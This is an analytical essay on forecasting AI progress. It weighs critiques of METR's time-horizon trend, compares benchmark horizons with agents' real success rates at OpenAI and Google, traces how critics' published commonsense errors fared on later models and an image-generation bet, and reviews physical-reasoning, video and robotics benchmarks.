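METR guards against leakage by keeping most of its tasks unpublished. In their joint 2025 criticism, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised this and the warnings in METR's technical paper. They accused METR of leaving the warnings out of its blog and tweets, after which people on social media made even stronger claims. One post predicted that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy mental tasks that take more than an hour. The accusation about the blog is only partly fair, because METR said in its announcement that current models could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that it was unclear how the measured progress corresponded to real-world impact.

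Marcus adds in a 2026 article that a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't show that a model can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. He also suspects that much of the recent gain came from added tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. Gains from tools count as much as any others when forecasting AI of any kind, but the source of a gain matters for predicting which abilities will improve next, since a program that checks code doesn't help a model discuss a film.

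Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. His main objections are that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. On the first point, he can quote METR's own paper, which lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also notes that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks.

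Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their tasks for messiness and found that AI models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but that success rates had risen at a similar pace on messier and tidier ones. This is probably the best evidence that the gap stays constant, but it covers only tasks that a computer can score, which limits how messy they can be.

According to Fox in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, one of METR's researchers has also published a defence of the method. In response to the kind of complaint Witkin makes about the human times, a separate reanalysis is relevant. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's testers were systematically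 faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as the testers differed among themselves, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people. If it had, METR's times for the long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional's, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. Witkin is right that the sample is too small to determine the level of the trend, but it doesn't follow that the slope is meaningless.

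### METR's update of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, partly addresses these criticisms. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential, with the doubling time of about 3.6 months that The Information reported.

METR also tested models on two kinds of work that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In the first test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of the report in *MIT Technology Review*. In the second test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

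One plausible reason models do better at checkable work than at judgement is that developers train them by rewarding answers a computer can check. Choosing a new research direction is hard to reward this way, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Benchmarks consist mostly of checkable tasks, so this training could raise scores faster than it improves other work, which would widen the gap.

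Models are getting better at evaluation design, however. A year earlier, METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without METR wanting to use it. An improvement of that size in one year suggests that skill at checkable tasks carries over at least partly, or that developers have found ways to train judgement too. But two verbal grades are not enough to fit a curve, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

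Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work to reach.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have started to publish how well their agents do on their employees' tasks. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these figures with projections from benchmarks, using the 80% horizon. This was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for errors in the agents' tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

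The benchmark horizons in this comparison are projected from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. The projected horizon was about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and about six hours at Google, 41 times as long. The nine-hour figure is at least plausible, because GPT-6 Astra has a reported 50% horizon of about a work week, and an 80% horizon a fifth as long would be eight hours.

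METR's and OpenAI's results differ in task, timing and marking. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need little background, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a vague request about a large body of private code. METR marks most tasks automatically, but everyday research seldom comes with a test to run, and OpenAI describes its success rates as estimates.

The largest part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's times come mainly from skilled people who were new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how much human work each of its own research tasks would take. On repairs to METR's own software, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task that takes METR's testers nine hours might take that researcher between 30 minutes and two hours. That would still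 be about two to seven times as long as 16 minutes. METR's comparison covered only a few repairs, so these figures are rough.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and on 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. The rate was 25% for code that runs finished models for users.

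Agents with low success rates can still be very useful to the people who work with them. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The poll was tiny and the company has an interest in the answer, but the preference makes sense because researchers choose what to delegate, discard the failures and repair the near misses. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, so researchers have to check it closely. In September, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's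 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Agents have had even less success when they had to satisfy an outside customer. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed on more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so this finding depends on OpenAI's data.

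OpenAI's success rates for two lengths of task allow a rough check. The lower half of this table comes from fitting METR's logistic curve to the upper half, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
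| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, the 50% horizon at OpenAI has grown almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon has hardly grown. The 19-month figure could be badly wrong, because such a curve always fits two points perfectly and the 80% figures lie far below the lengths in the data. The contrast does agree with what Naam found, though, so whether benchmark gains carry over may depend on how reliable an agent has to be.

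One possible cause is that some failures have little to do with the length of the task. If 15% of requests are impossible as written or fail because a tool breaks, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Better models could then double the 50% horizon several times while barely moving the 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures. He says it changes none of his main conclusions, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how many of these failures there were.

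OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rates exaggerate the progress if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they grew more ambitious. The effect could be large. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time, raising the share of monitoring from 30% to 50% would lift the average success rate from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

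Measurements of benchmark gains are uncertain too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public data behind AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. For the seven models with time horizons on both the original METR suite and Time Horizon 1.1, one doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. If the measure of real work stays the same, a revision like this makes the gap between benchmarks and real work appear to grow faster.

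Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in his record (73%) came from METR, which measured 26 of the systems at both 50% and 80% success. These measurements share tasks and methods, so an error in one is likely to affect the rest. METR's share partly reflects which systems and sources Costa selected, and he stresses that his record is a sample, not a census.

The audit found equally little data for forecasts that relate ability to computing power. Only seven systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers had withheld the training compute of every closed 2026 model in the sample, and METR had measured none of the 35 models whose parameters are public. Costa argues that a forecast with a date depends on particular versions of particular tests, not that forecasting is impossible. He says researchers should run enough of the same models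 on old and new versions to connect them. Detecting a 10% change in slope would take 23 to 31 models, and only six or seven were available.

For a long forecast, the size of the gap today matters much less than how fast it grows. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about 20 months if the doubling time is four months and about 35 months if it is seven. The next table shows when agents at OpenAI would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a working month, if in October 2026 they succeed on 80% of tasks that take 16 minutes.

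| Assumption | Date reached |
|---|---|
| No gap: nine hours already, doubling every 4 months | early 2028 |
| The gap stays at 33 times | late 2029 |
| The horizon at work doubles every 5 months | 2030 |
| The horizon at work doubles every 19 months | 2041 |

The first three dates are close enough that a forecast for 2036 would hardly change. The last date would overturn the forecast, because the horizon in 2036 would then be only about 21 hours.

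At 50% success, the evidence favours a mostly constant gap. Differences in human timing affect the level much more than the slope, messier tasks in METR's suite improved about as fast as tidy ones, and OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time only slightly longer than METR's. At 80% and above, the gap is probably growing, and training on checkable tasks is a reason to expect this. But the evidence is seven months of data from one company, whose researchers could change the tasks as they went. A forecaster can reasonably extend METR's trend to checkable software work with a delay of two or three years, but should not yet use it to predict when AI will do work that depends on judgement or has to be right almost every time. OpenAI could do a lot to settle the question by giving each new model the same sample of its researchers' past requests.

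## What became of the errors that critics listed?

Critics of language models have published lists of questions that then-current models got wrong. Asking later models the same questions shows how long the errors lasted. Most of the best-known errors disappeared within about three years, but new errors of the same kinds stayed easy to find. The two sides disagree about which of these facts a forecaster should rely on.

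### Two lists from 2020

Marcus published the first list in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He gave GPT-2 the beginning of a text and let it write the rest. It did well with famous cities, writing for example that someone who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek. But it also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, that two trophies plus one more made five, and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. Its answers also changed between attempts, giving Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic as the likely language of the same man from Delphi.

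Marcus was testing the old philosophical idea that a mind can learn everything from experience with almost nothing built in. GPT-2 had learned which kind of word should come next, such as a number or the name of a language, but in his view it had not learned to keep track of what was happening in the story. He took this as a sign that researchers should consider other approaches.

GPT-3 followed a few months later. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, that it had the same weaknesses. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions. Marcus and Davis sorted the errors into six types and published one example of each.

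In Marcus and Davis's example of biological reasoning, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it had followed a pattern from stories, in which people often die after drinking something they can't smell. A system that understood the situation would have worked out that grape juice is a drink.

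The critics' example of physical reasoning was a dining table wider than a doorway. GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half, when the natural solution is to tip the table on its side or take its legs off. In the psychological example, from a 1972 doctoral thesis, Janet plans to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. The expected continuation was that Jack would make Janet take the new top back. GPT-3's continuation was "He will get a top", which misses the point of Penny's objection.

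The six examples came from a set of 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The tests covered about 80 different questions, most of them asked at two settings of the model. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

### The same questions two and three years later

In June 2022, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and the six from the GPT-3 article. It got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the others. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained and who owns a stylish bathing suit. The new model still had him wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would normally be inappropriate and suggested how he might explain himself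 to the judge.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it the same 15 prompts, told it to answer briefly, and judged every answer correct. The table shows one or two prompts of each type, with Alexander's marks for 2022 and the reader's for 2023.

| Error type | Prompt | First answer | GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Two trophies, then one more | Five (GPT-2) | Right | Right |
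| Cause and effect | A bottle breaks and the water runs out | Drops of beer remain (GPT-2) | Wrong | Right |
| Object tracking | Keys left in a pub | In a genie's tower in England (GPT-2) | Wrong | Right |
| Object tracking | Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3) | Right | Right |
| Biological | Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | Right | Right |
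| Physical | Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Right | Right |
| Social | Lawyer with stained trousers | Bathing suit, without comment (GPT-3) | Half right | Right |
| Psychological | A second top for Jack | "He will get a top" (GPT-3) | Wrong | Right |
| Non sequitur | Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Someone founds a cremation association (GPT-3) | Right | Right |

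Readers have since tried individual items on later models. One prompt that GPT-2 failed on stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2 generated a continuation in which Peter had only just learned that Susan was a ghost. In a 2025 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader reported that a then-current model correctly answered that Peter loves Susan, and that the neighbouring examples in Marcus's essay no longer produced errors either.

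Alexander advised anyone disappointed by an AI system to wait a year or two. For these prompts, that was slightly optimistic but much closer to what happened than the expectation that the errors would persist. He wrote that Marcus might still be right that language models lack some human kind of intelligence, but that none of the published failures had turned out to depend on that lack.

### How the questions were chosen

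Alexander reran only questions that an older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed this out and ran the whole set on the newer model:

| | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

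Chance alone could easily produce a change of five points in samples of this size. Some answers had also got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

Retesting only the questions a model once failed can make it seem much better even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, by luck alone. It fails about 50 on the first run. If someone reruns only those 50 on the same model, it will get about 25 right, which looks like a large improvement. Rerunning only the 50 or so it got right would suggest an equally large decline.

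Luck of this kind may explain part of Alexander's 4.5 out of six, but not GPT-4's result. Even a model that had a three in four chance of getting each question right would get all 15 right only about once in 75 tries.

Because the full set was marked strictly, the count of successes also missed some progress. To count as a success, an answer had to have no clear mistakes in content and no serious faults in style. One prompt describes a diner with cold tomato soup and no spoon. In 2022, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because of the fork. But they also reported that bizarre answers had become much rarer than in 2020 and that the remaining errors were subtler.

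The choice of questions skewed the original tests against GPT-3. Marcus and Davis first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every question the game answered sensibly. They kept no record of the discarded questions, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 failed on everyday questions in general. They disclosed this themselves, called their totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the set to measure progress. Their comparison of 2020 with 2022 is therefore weak evidence too, although it is fairer than rerunning only the failures.

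The game had failed every question that Marcus and Davis kept, yet GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the tests. This suggests that a single failure depends heavily on the exact version and settings. The printed examples support this. Marcus and Davis ran most questions once at a setting that always picks the most likely continuation and once at a setting with some randomness. The sawn door answer came from the first setting. At the second, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which they marked as a success. The cremation answer came from the random setting, while the other setting produced a cigarette butt stuck in the glass, which they also marked as a success. The article printed the failing version in both cases, with a link to the complete results.

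Marcus and Davis considered this inconsistency the real fault. GPT-3 correctly called the mixture of juices safe when they turned the story into a multiple-choice question with a long introduction, but a user can't know in advance which wording will work. An optimist would answer that the model had the relevant knowledge but used it unreliably. If so, the errors should become rarer with better training, as these did.

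### Were the questions fair?

GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and a surprising story can be a good continuation. In *Humans vs. Gary Marcus*, Surge AI describes giving some of the prompts to its own workers. (The company sells human ratings of AI output, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed.) Of 15 people, six put the lawyer in the bathing suit, seven put him in trousers and two avoided the choice. About half continued the story of the keys left in a pub by putting the keys somewhere else. A third of the answers to the prompts about Mykonos, Hamburg and Trenton named a language other than the obvious one.

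Many of these people were plainly joking. One claimed to speak Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*. A person who jokes about a lawyer wearing a bathing suit to court knows that lawyers don't do this, but the same sentence from GPT-3 could be a mistake. Still, the experiment shows that the prompts could not distinguish a confused system from a playful one. Alexander addressed this by rewording the doubtful prompts. When he asked directly where the keys were, the 2022 model answered that they were on the table in the bar, and when he asked for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered English.

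Ambiguity excuses some of the failures but not all. For example, nobody has suggested a reading of the grape juice story in which the drinker's death is a sensible outcome.

### The bet on pictures

The longest-running test of Alexander's optimism was about images. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when the prompt called for lipstick on the fox, the model often put it on the astronaut. The ability to combine parts as a description specifies is called compositionality. Alexander had written that problems like this would probably go away with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E lacked a model of the world and that a real solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

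Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image generator five prompts and have it make ten images for each. One prompt asked for a stained-glass image of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

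Three months later, Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had gained access to Google's Imagen and thought it had correctly drawn the cat in a top hat, the llama with a bell on its tail and the farmer with a red basketball. Because Imagen did not generate people, he had accepted robots in their place. His readers protested, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his company's raters check the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won.

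| Date | System | Prompts right, out of five | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The Imagen 3 pictures came from a reader, who graded them more generously in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* than Alexander did. Three out of five would have been enough to win, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and let the bet run its full term. GPT-4o then got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

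Vitor conceded too, but complained about how Alexander had treated him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit what the models could do, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised.

The optimists were right about the outcome of the bet but wrong about some of the details. Success took two and a half to three years rather than a few months. Alexander had also predicted that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger than DALL-E 2, "otherwise basically no different", and able to solve all the problems. DALL-E 3 succeeded on two of the five prompts, and the system that succeeded on all five was a chat model that can also make pictures. Other forecasters were also too confident about the date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast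 of 85 people on *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90% for a win that year.

### Fixed questions and fixed abilities

After each of Alexander's two victories, Marcus replied that fixing particular questions doesn't fix the class of error. In 2022, he agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had gone up, but he gave a new example of a failure. Adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts was popular then because it raised scores on some benchmarks. Davis tried it on a question about when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, based on the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

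The full rerun of June 2022 contains further evidence for him, because many of its questions are variants of one another. The newer GPT-3's answers correctly predicted that a cigarette would leave ash in the lemonade and that a cookie would fall apart in it, but its napkin answer implausibly had the drinker getting bits of napkin all over his shirt. Its answers correctly treated bleach in cranberry juice as dangerous but predicted that suntan lotion would have no effect unless the drinker was allergic to it. A forecaster who had checked only the cigarette and bleach questions would have concluded that the model had mastered both kinds of problem.

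Published questions can also become easier for models if they leak into the training data. Training on pages about GPT-3's mistakes might not help a model much, since those pages repeat the wrong answers, but developers can pay people to write correct answers to these questions and many similar ones. Developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether they have done this.

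Outsiders can run an altered-item test, in which they change a known question slightly and see whether the system still answers correctly. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each prompt in 2022 and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's questions by hand. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of items and got equally good answers. These were informal checks on a handful of questions, but they make it unlikely that memorised answers account for most of the improvement.

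The argument about pictures followed the same pattern. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted in 2025 that Alexander had won his bet, but called it stupid because developers can train a system to handle any known set of prompts. Alexander had written that AI would "master" compositionality, which five successes did not establish. Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4o could easily be shown to succeed on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus had found this himself when he asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he judged GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. So the two agree that the system learned something more general than the five prompts, but disagree about how general.

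Marcus then asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage in a given order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. The prompt is longer than those in the bet, but that probably doesn't fully explain the failures. If GPT-4o got each of about eight details right 90% of the time, independently, it would draw the whole scene correctly 43% of the time and fail four times in a row only about 10% of the time. Dogs with five legs are probably harder for it than ravens with keys, because almost every dog in the pictures it learned from has four legs. That fits Marcus's view that such systems rely on familiar patterns.

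Alexander himself found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. If he is right, a system that draws part of the picture, checks it against the prompt and continues should do much better. This fix relies on planning and self-checking as well as a larger model, so it is closer to a change of method than his slogan about size suggests.

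### Are the newer lists out of date?

Todd argues in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that Marcus had begun to list as failures tasks that existing systems could already do. A critic who lists current failures has to test the best current systems. Todd argues that reasoning models do much better on such tasks because they can double-check their work. He still regards them as fundamentally language models, with a lot of extra training by reward.

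If Todd is right about the examples, they are worthless as evidence of what AI can't do, even if Marcus's general argument is sound. The charge doesn't apply to everything Marcus published in 2025, since his collection of failed pictures that June included some from o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. When a reader on Astral Codex Ten made the similar complaint that models now handled all his old examples, Marcus answered that well-known questions are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train on them. He added that his main claim in 2022, which he thought still held, was that more training data alone would not fix false statements and bad reasoning.

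Todd's facts support Marcus on that narrower claim as much as they count against him. If training by reward fixed errors that larger training sets had not, then size alone was not enough to fix them.

In 2025, Marcus took less than an hour to find half a dozen mistakes by GPT-4o that a teenager would notice, and he predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Others can check this forecast with new questions, so training a model on the old ones would not be enough to refute it. But "easy" needs a definition. In 2022, Marcus had allowed that it might take three paragraphs rather than one to break GPT-4, and by that standard errors could become steadily harder to provoke without proving him wrong. A fairer test would fix the time allowed and the kinds of question beforehand, use the best system available, and count both successful and failed attempts.

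## How well do current systems reason about the physical world?

The best language models now answer written questions about everyday objects roughly as well as people do, but they still can't load a washing machine when they control a robot. Researchers test physical reasoning in four ways. They ask systems questions in words, have them judge whether a filmed event is possible, compare the videos they generate with real ones, and let them control robots.

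### LeCun's phone on a table

The best-known argument that text can't teach a machine how objects behave comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of putting a phone on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the phone will move with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

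ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer the question little more than a year later. By then, many people had discussed the interview online, so the models may have picked up the answer from them. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, provide better evidence of what models can learn from text, because they discarded every question they found on the web. They wrote 320 yes-or-no questions, meant to surprise the reader, about 16 kinds of relation, such as whether a credit card can fit inside a wool fibre and whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil.

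Collier and colleagues compared the answers of several language models with those of 61 people. One of the largest versions of GPT-3 fell within the human range on half of the relations, while the three smallest fell outside it. The larger model was weakest on what parts things have, what fits inside what, and what objects can be used for. ChatGPT did much better on the qualities of objects, but still scored at the low end of the human range on several relations between parts and wholes. These models had therefore learned a good deal about objects from text. Although people rarely write that a phone moves with its table, they do write about drinks spilling when someone bumps into a table.

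LeCun's wider argument compares amounts of data. In talks in 2025, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two million bytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

A large language model trains on about 30 trillion word pieces of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. A small child has thus seen about as much data as the model gets from text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But bytes of video and text are hard to compare, because successive moments of a child's view are nearly identical, while writers leave out most of what readers don't need. Blind children also learn how objects behave, through touch and movement.

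LeCun wants developers to build world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. They would predict an abstract description of the scene and ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf. He founded the company AMI Labs to build them, and still thinks language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence.

### Questions in words

Models now score about the same as the human baseline on SimpleBench. Each question has six possible answers, and a model's score is its average over five attempts. Many questions are about social situations or trick wordings, so the score only partly measures physical reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025, and Claude Fable had reached 81.9% by June 2026. A copy of the results from September 2026 lists Claude Fable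 5.1 at 86.6%, but the site that published the copy could not recheck the figure.

The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people who answered only 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The model's scores of 86.6% and 81.9% are therefore both too close to the baseline to show whether it is better or worse than people.

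### Judging what happens in a video

To test whether a system can tell possible events from impossible ones, researchers borrowed a method from the study of infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. *IntPhys* (2018) requires a system to give a plausibility score to videos of both kinds. Some video models don't produce such a score, so researchers calculate one from the model's surprise at each frame, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains. If the model has learned how objects behave, a ball that passes through a wall should produce more surprise than one that bounces off.

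*IntPhys 2* (2025), which Meta released alongside its world-model research, is a harder version of IntPhys with more complex scenes. It tests whether models understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. Most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost always right. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since. However, Astra was still about 40 percentage points behind people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which mixes physical and social questions.

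Other video tests can overstate a model's ability, because the model may guess the answer from the setting or the wording of the question. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a test called MVP that makes such guessing harder. MVP pairs two very similar videos with the same question but opposite answers, and a model must get both right to earn credit. A model that relies on the question alone gives the same answer twice and fails. If there are two possible answers, random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right.

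The results on *IntPhys 2* are a problem for both sides of the argument about text. They show that knowing facts about objects in words is not enough to follow a scene, but models trained on large amounts of video failed too. *IntPhys* gives some support to LeCun's proposal for abstract prediction, because systems that predicted the outlines of objects did better than earlier ones that predicted pixels. However, the systems that predicted outlines still did much worse when something blocked the view of an object.

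### Generating video that obeys physical law

Video generators produce events instead of judging them, and their videos can look realistic even when the physics is wrong. For a test called Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 real scenes involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. A generator is given the opening of a scene, as a still image or a few seconds of film, and has to produce the next five seconds. A program compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos.

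The researchers filmed every scene twice to set a baseline, rather than using human scores. A generated video scores 100% if it is as close to the real one as the two real recordings are to each other. The best generator scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

A later team reports scoring about 63% in a 2025 competition based on the test (*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, 2026). It had an existing generator produce several candidate videos and used V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, to steer it towards the more plausible ones. The gain came from adding a tool of the kind LeCun recommends, not from using a larger generator. The score is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a generated video can obey every physical law and still lose marks if its outcome differs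 from the one in the recording.

### Controlling a robot

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for two-armed robots. It has 42 simulated tasks in five groups, which test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar instructions. Each system tries every simulated task 50 times, and its overall score is the average of its five group scores. Another 18 tasks use real robots with cameras on the head and each wrist. Three people score each recording of these tasks without knowing which system controlled the robot.

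When a system fails at the real tasks, the robot's body is not the main obstacle, because people can do them by steering the same robot arms remotely. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task this way. The 1,800 demonstrations last 17.9 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each.

Until recently, language models mostly planned for robots and left the movements to other software. In Google's 2022 SayCan system, for example, a language model divided a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. GPT-6 Astra can itself choose the exact positions for a gripper. It briefly led RoboDojo's results in September 2026, ahead of models built for robots.

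Astra's lead came mainly from tasks that require more knowledge than dexterity. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so a few more precision tasks could have put one of them first. Pairing Astra with π0.5, a model built for robots, gave a 48% success rate on part of RoboDojo, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

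Anthropic reported further gains for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that the model controlled RoboDojo's simulated robot better than the other leading general models Anthropic tested with the same software. Anthropic says it also beat most systems built for robots, which implies that some of those systems were still ahead.

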